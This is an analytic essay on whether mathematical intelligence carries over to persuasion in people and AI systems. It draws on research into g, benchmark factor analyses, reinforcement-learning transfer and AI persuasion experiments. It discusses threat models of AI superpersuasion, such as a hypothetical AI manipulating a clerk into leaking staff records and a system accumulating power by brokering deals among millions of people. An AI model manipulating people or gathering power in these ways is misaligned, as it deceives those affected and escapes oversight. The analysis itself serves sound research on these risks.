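*Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 experts in mathematics with 109 novices of similar age, sex and level of education. The experts remembered meaningful mathematical material better and were more creative on mathematical tasks, but the two groups did not differ on tests of general creativity. Because the novices were about as well educated, the comparison removes some of the difference in general ability that might exist between mathematicians and the public. The study is therefore better evidence about what mathematical expertise adds than about how creative mathematicians are compared with most people.

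Even within a field, skill doesn't always carry over fully. Sala and colleagues cite work on chess players and doctors who performed noticeably worse when they moved from their own speciality to a neighbouring one.

Judgement is harder to study than memory, because researchers have to wait to see who was right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked political forecasts for about two decades and reported in 2005 that experts were hardly more accurate about their own regions and topics than about others. This is weak evidence that good judgement carries over between fields, because the gap was small only because the experts did poorly in their own. Experts in subjects like mathematics or chess, who get quick and reliable feedback, have a much larger advantage to lose when they leave their field.

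Linus Pauling is the usual cautionary tale. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and later recommended large doses of vitamin C for cancer, which trials at the Mayo Clinic found to be of no benefit. One case proves little, since nobody keeps count of the laureates who give sensible advice outside their fields. But many people did take Pauling's advice, and his prize was presumably one reason. A reputation can carry over to a new field when the judgement behind it does not, and a persuader can make use of that. (Whether experts are themselves harder to persuade is a different question.)

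### Are clever people better at getting their way?

Researchers have studied whether intelligent people are good at school much more than whether they are more persuasive. The well-studied activity closest to persuasion is negotiation, which researchers can score in money or points.

Negotiation researchers long believed that individual differences hardly mattered. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein challenged that belief in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* with a meta-analysis in which cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits helped predict negotiation outcomes. The professor's skill at haggling may therefore be related to their academic ability.

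*Sense and sensibility* found otherwise in a simulated negotiation between a job candidate and a recruiter. General mental ability was unrelated to the results, but skill at recognising emotions did predict them. Pairs that included someone good at reading emotions gained more in total, and the extra points went to that person's counterpart. One experiment can't overturn a meta-analysis, but it shows how much depends on which outcome researchers measure. Someone who is good at finding deals that benefit both sides may not be good at getting a clerk to hand over staff records against his employer's interest.

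Neither result gives the correlation between intelligence and persuasiveness. For comparison, Akbay puts the correlation between IQ-type scores and job performance at around 0.2, although many industrial psychologists, who correct for measurement error, report higher figures.

### What a correlation of 0.3 predicts

Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that mathematical and persuasive ability correlate at 0.3 and that both follow a bell curve. The best prediction of someone's persuasive ability is then

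expected persuasion = 0.3 × mathematics

with both in standard deviations from the average. Take a person who is four standard deviations above average in mathematics, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches. Her expected level in persuasion is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average, or about the top 12%. She is probably more persuasive than most people, but any room of ten will usually contain somebody about as good.

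Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because, to be that good at mathematics, a person needs a lot of whatever helps with both abilities and a lot of what helps only with mathematics. The second part doesn't make her more persuasive.

The prediction is only an average, and individuals vary widely around it. About one in ten people at this level of mathematics would be less persuasive than the average person, while about one in 600 would also be at least four standard deviations above average in persuasion. That is about fifty times the rate in the general population, but still a small share of great mathematicians. In a country of 60 million adults, roughly 1,900 people would be at this level or higher in mathematics, and about four of them would also be at least that high in persuasion.

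By the same arithmetic, the 1,900 most persuasive people would average only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics.

With a higher correlation, the expected levels of the two abilities would be closer. At 0.7, the same mathematician's expected level in persuasion would be 2.8 standard deviations above average, or about the top 0.3%. That would be remarkable, but thousands of people would still be more persuasive.

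### Beyond the human range

We shouldn't assume that the same formula holds for superhuman scores. For an IQ of 10,000, which is 660 standard deviations above average, it would predict persuasive ability 198 standard deviations above average.

The formula summarises how existing people differ, and it may not hold beyond the range of human ability. Between the ages of 5 and 15, a boy grows from about 110 to 170 centimetres, or 6 centimetres a year. Extending that line to age 40 would make him 3.2 metres tall. The line fits well for those ten years but fails once he stops growing. Spearman thought that something similar happens to g, since he found weaker correlations among abler people than among less able ones. Later studies have often found the same pattern, though not always.

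Correlations between abilities in people also may not hold for anything else. Among people, quick and accurate arithmetic is a fairly good sign of a large vocabulary. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive but has no vocabulary. The human correlation doesn't apply to it because its ability didn't develop the way a person's does.

How far the correlation would hold for another kind of mind depends on why it exists in people. If Spearman was right and a single ability contributes to everything, then a system with vastly more of that ability should be better at everything that depends on it, possibly including persuasion. This explanation supports the popular argument most, but one would still have to show that the system's skill at mathematics came from that ability and not from something narrower, as a calculator's does. On Thomson's account, the answer depends on how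 many of the processes used in mathematics are also useful in persuasion, and a system might do mathematics with quite different processes from ours. If abilities correlate because they help one another grow during childhood, the answer would depend on how the system learned.

An AI system that is superhuman at mathematics might still be a superb persuader, for instance if its makers had also trained it on millions of conversations. The correlation between abilities in people is the wrong evidence for deciding this. Researchers have to measure whether an AI system's scores in different fields rise together by testing AI systems.

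## Does ability in one field carry over to others in AI systems?

Wang argues for carry-over by pointing out that in the two years after AI models began to do well on the AIME, they also became good at coding, cybersecurity and "agentic" work, in which a model completes a task of many steps by itself. In the post that Raj quotes, Wang wrote that the remaining obstacle to models far surpassing people in every field is "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

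There are good reasons to expect ability to carry over more in AI systems than in people. A number theorist has to find time to learn negotiation, whereas developers train a language model on textbooks in both subjects before anyone uses it. The same network then writes both proofs and sales emails. If training on proofs makes it better at keeping track of a long argument, that improvement can also help it persuade people.

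Wang's argument also depends on problems being rankable from easy to hard, so that a system able to solve the hardest can solve the others. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that problems can be ranked this way in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. Any single score is therefore one of many equally plausible scores, which would rank the same systems differently.

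They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some fields, subhuman in others, and prone to errors that few people would make. An image classifier might label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. In their view, this mistake doesn't prove the classifier is stupid, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on one kind of task, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't prove broad ability.

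People who think AI ability is uneven can still be alarmed by it. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV. He also calls AI capabilities "spiky", because models are "already in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics but can still lack common sense. He named persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as among the abilities that matter most in a system that might not follow human intentions. He seems to think persuasion should be watched separately, rather than expected to improve along with mathematics.

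How uneven AI models' abilities are is an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that measuring ability on a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. In current models, many of these correlations are strong.

### One factor across many benchmarks

Researchers can run a factor analysis on AI systems by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variance, about twice g's usual share in people. The figure is lower in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer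 cites an earlier analysis of 591 models that found 66%.

These figures support Wang less strongly than they appear to, because a large factor could have several causes, as with g in people, and some of those causes involve no common ability.

One is that newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample that spans several years. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he removed this trend, the factor's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%.

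Another is model size. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed the scores of many open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of the scores that could be predicted from each model's number of parameters. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. The evidence for this is mixed, since 0.48 is still a substantial correlation. The dominant factor also split into two of similar weight when Kearns rescaled the scores to stretch differences near the top and bottom, without accounting for size. Size could also act through a common ability, if larger networks are better at something that every task needs.

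Shared training data and developers' effort are harder to control for. Companies train their models on overlapping internet text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Suppose each company has separate mathematics and French teams, and richer companies hire better people for both. Scores in mathematics and French will then correlate across companies, even if work on mathematics never improves a model's French. Factor analysis can't distinguish this from a single ability, in AI systems or in people.

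Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the factor's share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after that, when developers had begun training models to reason at length. But the last group contains only four models. He also notes that, with the factor removed, the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks are mostly negative and average −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when five tests depend about equally on a factor, removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero, and that alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25.

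All five of his benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and none involves persuading anyone. A factor that explains scores on such tests may not explain much else. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. That factor remained after a statistical correction for reasoning ability, so creativity in models seems to vary partly independently of reasoning, and persuasiveness could too.

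### Training on mathematics alone

A more direct test is to train a model only on mathematics and see what else improves. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions, here from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on four benchmarks of each kind. For imitation, it uses whichever of the two runs scored higher at mathematics.

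| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but their four scores average 51.0.)

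Huan and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved its other skills. Its score on a programming benchmark rose from 29.7 to 40.6 without any training on code. Training it by imitation instead improved its mathematics nearly as much but weakened other skills, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3. They also examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found the same contrast between the two methods.

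Most of the gains outside mathematics come from two benchmarks, one on planning and one on answering questions in conversation, where the untrained model scored only about 10%. It may have failed to give answers in the expected form, which almost any training in answering questions could fix. Without those two benchmarks, reinforcement learning added about 10 points on other reasoning and 4 on the tests with little reasoning, compared with 26 on mathematics. So ability did carry over, but the gains shrank as the tasks became less like mathematics.

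Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much each one disturbs the model's internal workings. On mathematics, their measure of disturbance was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for imitation. But disturbance can't be the whole explanation, because on the tests with little reasoning the measure was almost the same for both, 36.9 and 38.2, although one model had improved and the other had lost more than half its score.

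Another clue is that the words reinforcement learning made more likely were mostly logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task. If the connectives reflect a habit of raising objections and drawing consequences, that habit would help with any problem solved in steps, as Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of common elements would predict. It might also help a persuader to plan an argument, though not to notice that the clerk has become suspicious.

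### Fields with an answer key

Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, as the details of the method show. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. In the version Huan and colleagues used, each attempt then receives credit according to how it compares with the others:

credit = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

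If two attempts out of eight are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. The program can repeat this for thousands of problems without a person reading any of the answers. The same method works for programming, because a computer can run the code and check it against a set of tests, and for formal proofs, because Lean can check them.

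The method is hard to apply where nobody can check the answer. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was wise, and people disagree about which poem is better. Developers can ask people to rate the output, or train a second model to predict those ratings, but both are less reliable than an answer key. This limitation would explain much of the spikiness that Turner describes, and it fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the methods behind the Riemann proof will extend to whatever "you can definitely test".

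It also weakens Wang's inference from the hardest problems to all the others. Models may have improved so much at mathematics partly because answers are easy to check. If so, they could still lag in a far less intellectually demanding field because success there is slow or expensive to measure.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The most detailed evidence on whether general ability makes a model more persuasive comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for one side of a political issue. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their agreement with that side an average of 9.4 points higher than a control group did.

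The researchers varied several things that might make a model more persuasive, including scale (the computing power used for the initial training on text) and post-training (everything developers do to a model after that).

| What changed | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Developer's post-training | Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale | 3.5 |
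| Post-training for persuasion | Open models, with or without a second model to choose their replies | 2.3 |
| Prompting | An instruction to use facts and evidence, or only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | With or without information about the target | 0.4 |

General training carries over to persuasion. The ordinary versions of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points, although the research team had not trained them to persuade. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were reliably more persuasive.

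But scale adds only modestly to persuasiveness. If the trend continued, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest then available would be only 3.2 points more persuasive, slightly less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Computing power is not the same as intelligence, and a trend fitted to models from early 2025 or earlier may not hold for later ones. Even within the study, larger models were not reliably more persuasive among those that companies had post-trained themselves. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be much larger than GPT-4o, were less persuasive than its newer version.

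Each additional factual claim a model made was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasiveness, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. The claims didn't have to be true to be persuasive. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, however, so the inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims.

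Combining everything that helped could raise the effect to an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These are large effects for one conversation. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Wang could well be right that intelligence is no longer the main thing models lack in this field. Post-training and prompting, which are roughly what he means by know-how, together mattered more than scale. But this counts against the popular argument that raw intelligence makes a persuader irresistible.

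### Are the more capable models more persuasive?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) allows a rough comparison of four recent models, which were tested on Americans in August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 22 percentage points, and Grok 4 raised it by 19. On the minimum wage, the figures were 16 and 13. Yet Grok 4 was not the weakest model in general. Its developer, xAI, had reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, about double that of OpenAI's o3.

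The gap between Claude and Grok is only about two standard errors on each issue, but Claude also came first and Grok last in a second experiment with newer models from the other companies. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that gains in general ability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness. They point out that the new models outperformed campaign advertisements, which an older model had not done in a similar study. Newer models could be more persuasive on the whole even if the order within a generation depends on how each company trains its models. Four models are too few to tell, because the rankings by ability and persuasiveness would match perfectly one time in 24 even if the two were unrelated.

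They also found that instructions to use information, the best prompt in the 2025 study, reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17 points to 13, so a prompt that works for one model may not work for the next.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested six models, of which Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best. When the researchers held models to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models were no less intelligent under these limits, so part of their persuasiveness must have come from how much they could write, though short messages also leave less room for a clever argument.

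The comparison with the most models is *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), which ran nine automated tests on 15 models, from a small open one to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. None of the tests uses human targets, and in most of them another AI plays the target. In one, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat, and in another it plays a con artist who asks for donations. The tests ranked the models in different orders, with an average correlation between rankings of only 0.25. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. If persuasiveness were one ability, the rankings should have been much more alike.

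General capability predicted rankings on most tests of honest argument, but on only one of the three manipulation tests that the team compared with capability. This is partly because the more capable models often refused to manipulate, and a refusal counted as zero. Persuasion scores therefore measure willingness as well as ability, and the low scores don't show that a capable model would be bad at manipulation if someone trained it not to refuse. But refusals lowered the agreement between the tests by only about a quarter, so the tests probably also require different skills.

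### Learning to persuade

To learn persuasion the way models learn mathematics, a system would need feedback on which of its attempts worked. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, using 56,283 conversations with people's ratings from before and after. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the effect of the older GPT-4o. For the companies' own models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no reliable effect, so feedback on the model's own attempts helped more than good examples, as in the mathematics experiment.

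At nine minutes each, those conversations took about 8,400 hours of people's time, or four years of full-time work. A program could mark the same number of answers to mathematics problems in minutes. A developer can also give a model the same problem a thousand times, but can't repeat a first conversation with the same person. Wang treats experimentation as a minor item among the things still missing, but in persuasion it means experiments on people, which can't run any faster than people read and reply.

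This makes learning slow, but not expensive by the standards of AI companies. At £12 an hour, the 8,400 hours would cost about £100,000. Some businesses could collect feedback for free. A chatbot that sells insurance generates a record of every sale, and checking whether a customer has paid is as easy as checking the answer to an AIME question. A chatbot used for fraud would get feedback just as easily. Turner expects models to get better at strategic thinking if people give them tasks like running a company, and they could get better at persuasion in the same way.

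Developers could avoid the wait by training a model to persuade simulated people. But a model's rank on one automated test is a poor predictor of its rank on another, so a model trained this way might learn the quirks of one simulated target without getting much better at persuading real clerks.

Feedback also becomes scarce where persuasion is hardest. When all eight attempts at a mathematics problem fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Rating opinions from 0 to 100 avoids this problem because the model can learn even from a two-point shift. A clerk who refuses every request for the staff records provides no such signal. Training on yes-or-no outcomes would therefore make a system better at persuading people who sometimes give in, but teach it little about persuading those who never have.

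## Is there a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded?

A clerk who has refused every request for the staff records might still agree to one that nobody has thought of yet, or he might refuse every possible request for them. His past refusals don't show which is true, because he has never faced a persuader far better than the best humans. Arguments about superpersuasion are mostly about how well we can infer what such a persuader could do from what persuaders have done so far.

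Almost anyone could convince the clerk within five minutes that 2 + 2 = 4, and few people believe that five minutes of talk could make him kill his grandmother. Most of the dispute concerns cases between these two, which we can divide roughly into five levels.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Explain a well-supported point, but not sell a car | Early chatbots |
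| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a good car salesman, or a friend who badly wants a favour | Millions of people |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause they would not have chosen | A few people in history |
| 4. Beyond any human | Do the same to far more people by tailoring the case to each, or get people to do some things they would normally never do | Nobody |
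| 5. Total control | Make anyone do anything their body is capable of | Nobody |

Superpersuasion starts at level 4. Persuading one careless employee to reveal a password takes only level 2, but persuading every employee to do so, including the one who wrote the security manual, would take at least level 4.

The case for total control is the weakest. It rests on the idea that every action follows from some state of the brain, which the right words or sounds might produce. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on particular neurons, but they had to insert light-sensitive proteins into the brain first. Attackers can change a photograph slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it, but they usually work from a copy of the classifier or test many pictures on it. Nobody has a copy of the clerk's brain, and he would notice if he were sent a thousand strange messages.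 Causing a seizure, which is a breakdown of normal brain activity, is also presumably much easier than making someone open a particular file and email it to a stranger.

### How good could a persuader get?

Arguments for level 4 usually start with the people at level 3. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. The best persuader in a village of 100 will rarely be the best in a city of a million, and the best in the city will rarely be the best in the world. At each stage, an observer might have mistaken the best persuader they knew for the best possible.

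This is a good argument against placing the limit exactly at the human record, but it doesn't show how far above the record the limit is. If persuasive talent follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. Multiplying the population by 10,000 adds 2.4 standard deviations, and multiplying it by another 8,000 adds only 1.5. The AI Futures Project thinks talent has a longer tail than a bell curve, in which case the best people would be further apart.

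History's great persuaders may also owe more to their circumstances than to their talent. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian tsar and tsarina, but they hoped he could heal their son's haemophilia, and noblemen unmoved by his charm murdered him. Steve Jobs was famous for his "reality distortion field", but he used it mostly to sell computers and phones that people turned out to want. In controlled trials, where circumstances are equal, human persuaders differ little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that elite debaters moved opinion less than four points further than randomly chosen members of the public.

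An AI could be more persuasive than any human without beating the best human at any one style of persuasion. Some people are won over by preaching, others by flattery, and others by patient explanation. Suppose there are 50 such styles, each of which works on 3% of people, independently of the rest. About 78% of people would be susceptible to at least one. A system that had mastered all 50 could therefore persuade most people, while a human specialist in one style could persuade only 3%. But the system would have to work out which style suits each person or get up to 50 tries, and someone who has just seen through flattery may be less open to preaching.

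Knowing the target well would help with that choice. An AI might infer what frightens someone and whom he admires from years of his messages. Personalisation added only 0.4 points in the 2025 study of British adults, but the models in that study had far less information about each person than a chatbot that people have confided in for years. Personalisation may also have diminishing returns. If people fall into a hundred or so types, and those of the same type respond to much the same appeals, an advertiser who has identified the types already has most of the benefit.

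An AI could also learn from more conversations than any salesman has in a lifetime. The AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently it would have to learn to get something useful from them. Most of those conversations don't record whether anybody changed their mind, so they are much less useful for training than their number suggests. But a system that learned something from one in 10,000 would still have tens of thousands of lessons a day.

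Natural selection may have brought people closer to the limit of ability in persuasion than in mathematics, leaving less room for improvement. Our ancestors presumably had to win others over to find mates and allies, but they didn't need number theory to survive. The AI Futures Project replies that there is no particular reason for evolution to have pushed any human ability to its maximum. Selection would also have favoured people who were hard to fool, but their defences could have evolved only against human persuaders.

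In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the example of playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to you, you check the board for what you missed. They call a player "efficient" relative to you if you can't predict any of the ways his play falls short. On this view, a clerk who says he would simply refuse is like an amateur who says he won't get checkmated. The clerk has considered the approaches he can think of, and a much stronger mind would use others.

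The clerk should take that seriously, but being unable to foresee a winning move doesn't mean that one exists. Noughts and crosses, for example, has no winning move against a competent opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress that a superintelligence wouldn't be omniscient, and give the example of advanced aliens who still couldn't state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens' estimate would be wrong, though we couldn't guess whether it was too high or too low.

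They also observe that Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most people, so intelligence can make up for having fewer resources, but only up to a point. The best chess program would probably lose to a mediocre player if it had to start with half its pieces. A persuader that can send the clerk only one email also has few resources, and the clerk can ignore the email without giving in, whereas a chess player who stops playing loses.

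### What belongs to the target

A message has to get past several obstacles before it achieves anything, and the quality of the argument affects only some of them. The clerk may not open the email. He may open it but not believe it. He may believe it but be unable to export the records without a manager's approval. In the simplest model, we multiply the chances:

compliance = chance he reads it × chance he agrees × chance he can act on it

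Suppose 40% of clerks read the message, 10% of those agree, and half of those who agree are able to act. The persuader succeeds with 2% of clerks. A perfect persuader, who convinced every reader, would succeed with 20%, and better arguments alone could not raise that figure.

This model holds the other two factors fixed, but a clever persuader would try to change them. It could write a better subject line, telephone instead, or persuade the manager as well. Inattention and friction therefore limit persuasion less than they seem to. They limit it most where the rules leave nobody any discretion, for example if the software can't export all the records at once.

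Distrust is another possible limit, and an AI may face more of it than a human would. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Researchers then categorized explanations from 584 people whose belief had weakened and 474 whose belief had not. Those who were persuaded mostly credited the AI's facts and logic. The others complained of thin evidence and a lack of depth, but also that the AI wasn't trustworthy or objective. A better persuader could fix the first two problems, but the third is partly a reaction to the persuader being an AI. The effect on belief did depend to some extent on how much people already trusted AI. A dishonest system could avoid this distrust by posing as a person, and an honest one might earn trust by being right for years.

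Prior beliefs slow persuasion but don't necessarily stop it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who opposed a policy before discussing it with an AI supported it afterwards. That is a lot for a conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, in which people had nothing to lose by changing their minds. We don't know how many of the other 52% would have come to support the policy after a much longer conversation.

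Another limit comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example, and forecasts of it become useless after about ten days. Better measurements help surprisingly little in such a system. If errors double every day, the extra time gained by measuring more precisely is

extra days = log₂(improvement in precision)

so measurements 100 times as precise extend the forecast by only 6.6 days. Individual neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions. If whole brains do too, even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly what the clerk will say next month, and it is harder to manipulate someone whose reactions one can't predict.

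Nobody knows how chaotic the brain as a whole is. A persuader also doesn't need to forecast a month ahead if it can watch the clerk's replies and adjust, much as a skilled pinball player controls the ball without being able to predict its path for the whole game. Unpredictability makes it hard to find one perfect email, but it is less of an obstacle to a persuader who talks to the clerk every day.

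### Einstein and the cat

The best-known argument that intelligence achieves little by itself comes from *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski that shares its title with Bostrom's book. Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour, but he can't talk it into going in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI on a server would have no body and, like him, would depend on talking. He adds that even Einstein, whom he describes as burly, would have had to use force rather than intelligence, and would have been scratched. His last example is the Australian army's failed attempt in the 1930s to defeat emus with machine guns.

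The Einstein version is therefore about physical force, and only the Hawking version is about persuasion. The comparison also leaves out that cats don't understand English. Hawking couldn't give his cat a reason, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing meant to persuade people. Cegłowski anticipates part of this objection when he says that a mind far more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That may be true of some minds, but it seems less likely of one trained on human writing.

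In practice, too, owners get cats into carriers by putting food inside or asking somebody else to lift the cat. Hawking could have asked one of his nurses. The two main replies to anyone who thinks the limit of persuasion is near are similar. A persuader can offer people something they want, and it can work through people who are already willing to help.

But both solutions need resources, which supports Cegłowski's broader point. An essay from the research group AI Impacts lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness as other routes to power, and finds no good reason to think that intelligence always beats them. By its estimate, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. It also suggests that people would soon develop "much better immune responses" to much better advertisements. Most people now delete emails from supposed foreign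 princes, which gives this idea some support, though fraudsters have adapted too.

### A prediction about self-interest

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the clearest forecast of a nearby limit in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

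They argue that machines beat people by a wide margin where human limitations, above all slowness, matter a great deal, as in chess. In many other fields, they think that people are already close to the limit and that most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because outcomes are partly random. For example, a scandal that nobody could have foreseen may decide an election, and a perfect sales pitch may fail because the customer slept badly.

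This prediction is narrower than it may sound. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that people can't be talked into harming themselves. Trained humans do that regularly, and the prediction would still hold if an AI only matched a team of professional swindlers. They also leave open whether an AI could be better at changing opinions. They criticise a set of tests in which the targets risked nothing, or at most gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. They admit that it isn't clear how to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, and that exception could be a large one. For example, an AI might succeed where people fail because it can write kindly to the same lonely person every day for two years, and somebody would have to decide whether that makes it better at persuasion or just more patient.

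The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at human level. It notes that the best forecasters in 1980 were professional pundits, and that selected "superforecasters", and then teams using software, later surpassed them. A limit set in 1980 at the pundits' level of accuracy would therefore have been too low.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) goes further and claims that events are already falsifying both predictions. On persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. It also cites several suicides linked to chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged in his attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The debates don't test the prediction, because agreeing with a debater has no consequences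 for the person who agrees. The suicides and the assassination attempt did have terrible consequences, but nobody can tell from such cases how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a trained human would have had less influence on the same vulnerable person. They are evidence that chatbots can contribute to some people harming themselves or others, which the prediction allows.

There is more evidence against the prediction about forecasting. According to the same essay, language models had already overtaken the median member of the public and were about a year behind superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes people who claim large profits from AI forecasts on prediction markets, and one who claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%. These are the builders' own reports, and the stock market result could be luck, but the blog's author believes them.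 If the forecasting prediction fails, it will weaken the general argument that people are close to the limit wherever chance plays a large part. The prediction about persuasion could still hold, because persuasion offers less feedback to learn from and the other person can refuse.

### Offering people what they want

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a persuader seldom needs people to act against their interests. The easiest way to get someone to do something is usually to find an action that benefits them and the persuader, and show them how they would benefit. An AI could persuade people at least whenever it can find and explain such an action, even if tricks and charm can achieve little.

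Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* shows how far persuasion can go in its account of Lyndon Johnson's years as the Democratic leader in the US Senate. The post gave Johnson almost no formal authority, and the two men who held it before him had both lost their seats. He noticed that senators often sat on committees they didn't much want. He treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, and got senators to swap them so that many ended up better off and in his debt. He did the same with votes, campaign money and local projects. Many senators made deals with him even though they disliked and distrusted him.

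This kind of influence would grow with a system's speed and reach. Among the Senate's 96 members at the time, there were 4,560 pairs who might have had something to trade. Among a million people, there are about 500 billion pairs. No human could keep track of what all those people want, but an AI system might. Each person could benefit from every deal they make and still dislike that the system arranging the deals gains power with each one. Refusing a deal wouldn't help much, because the person who refuses would lose its whole benefit while almost everyone else kept trading. Competition between several such systems might limit how much power each one gains.

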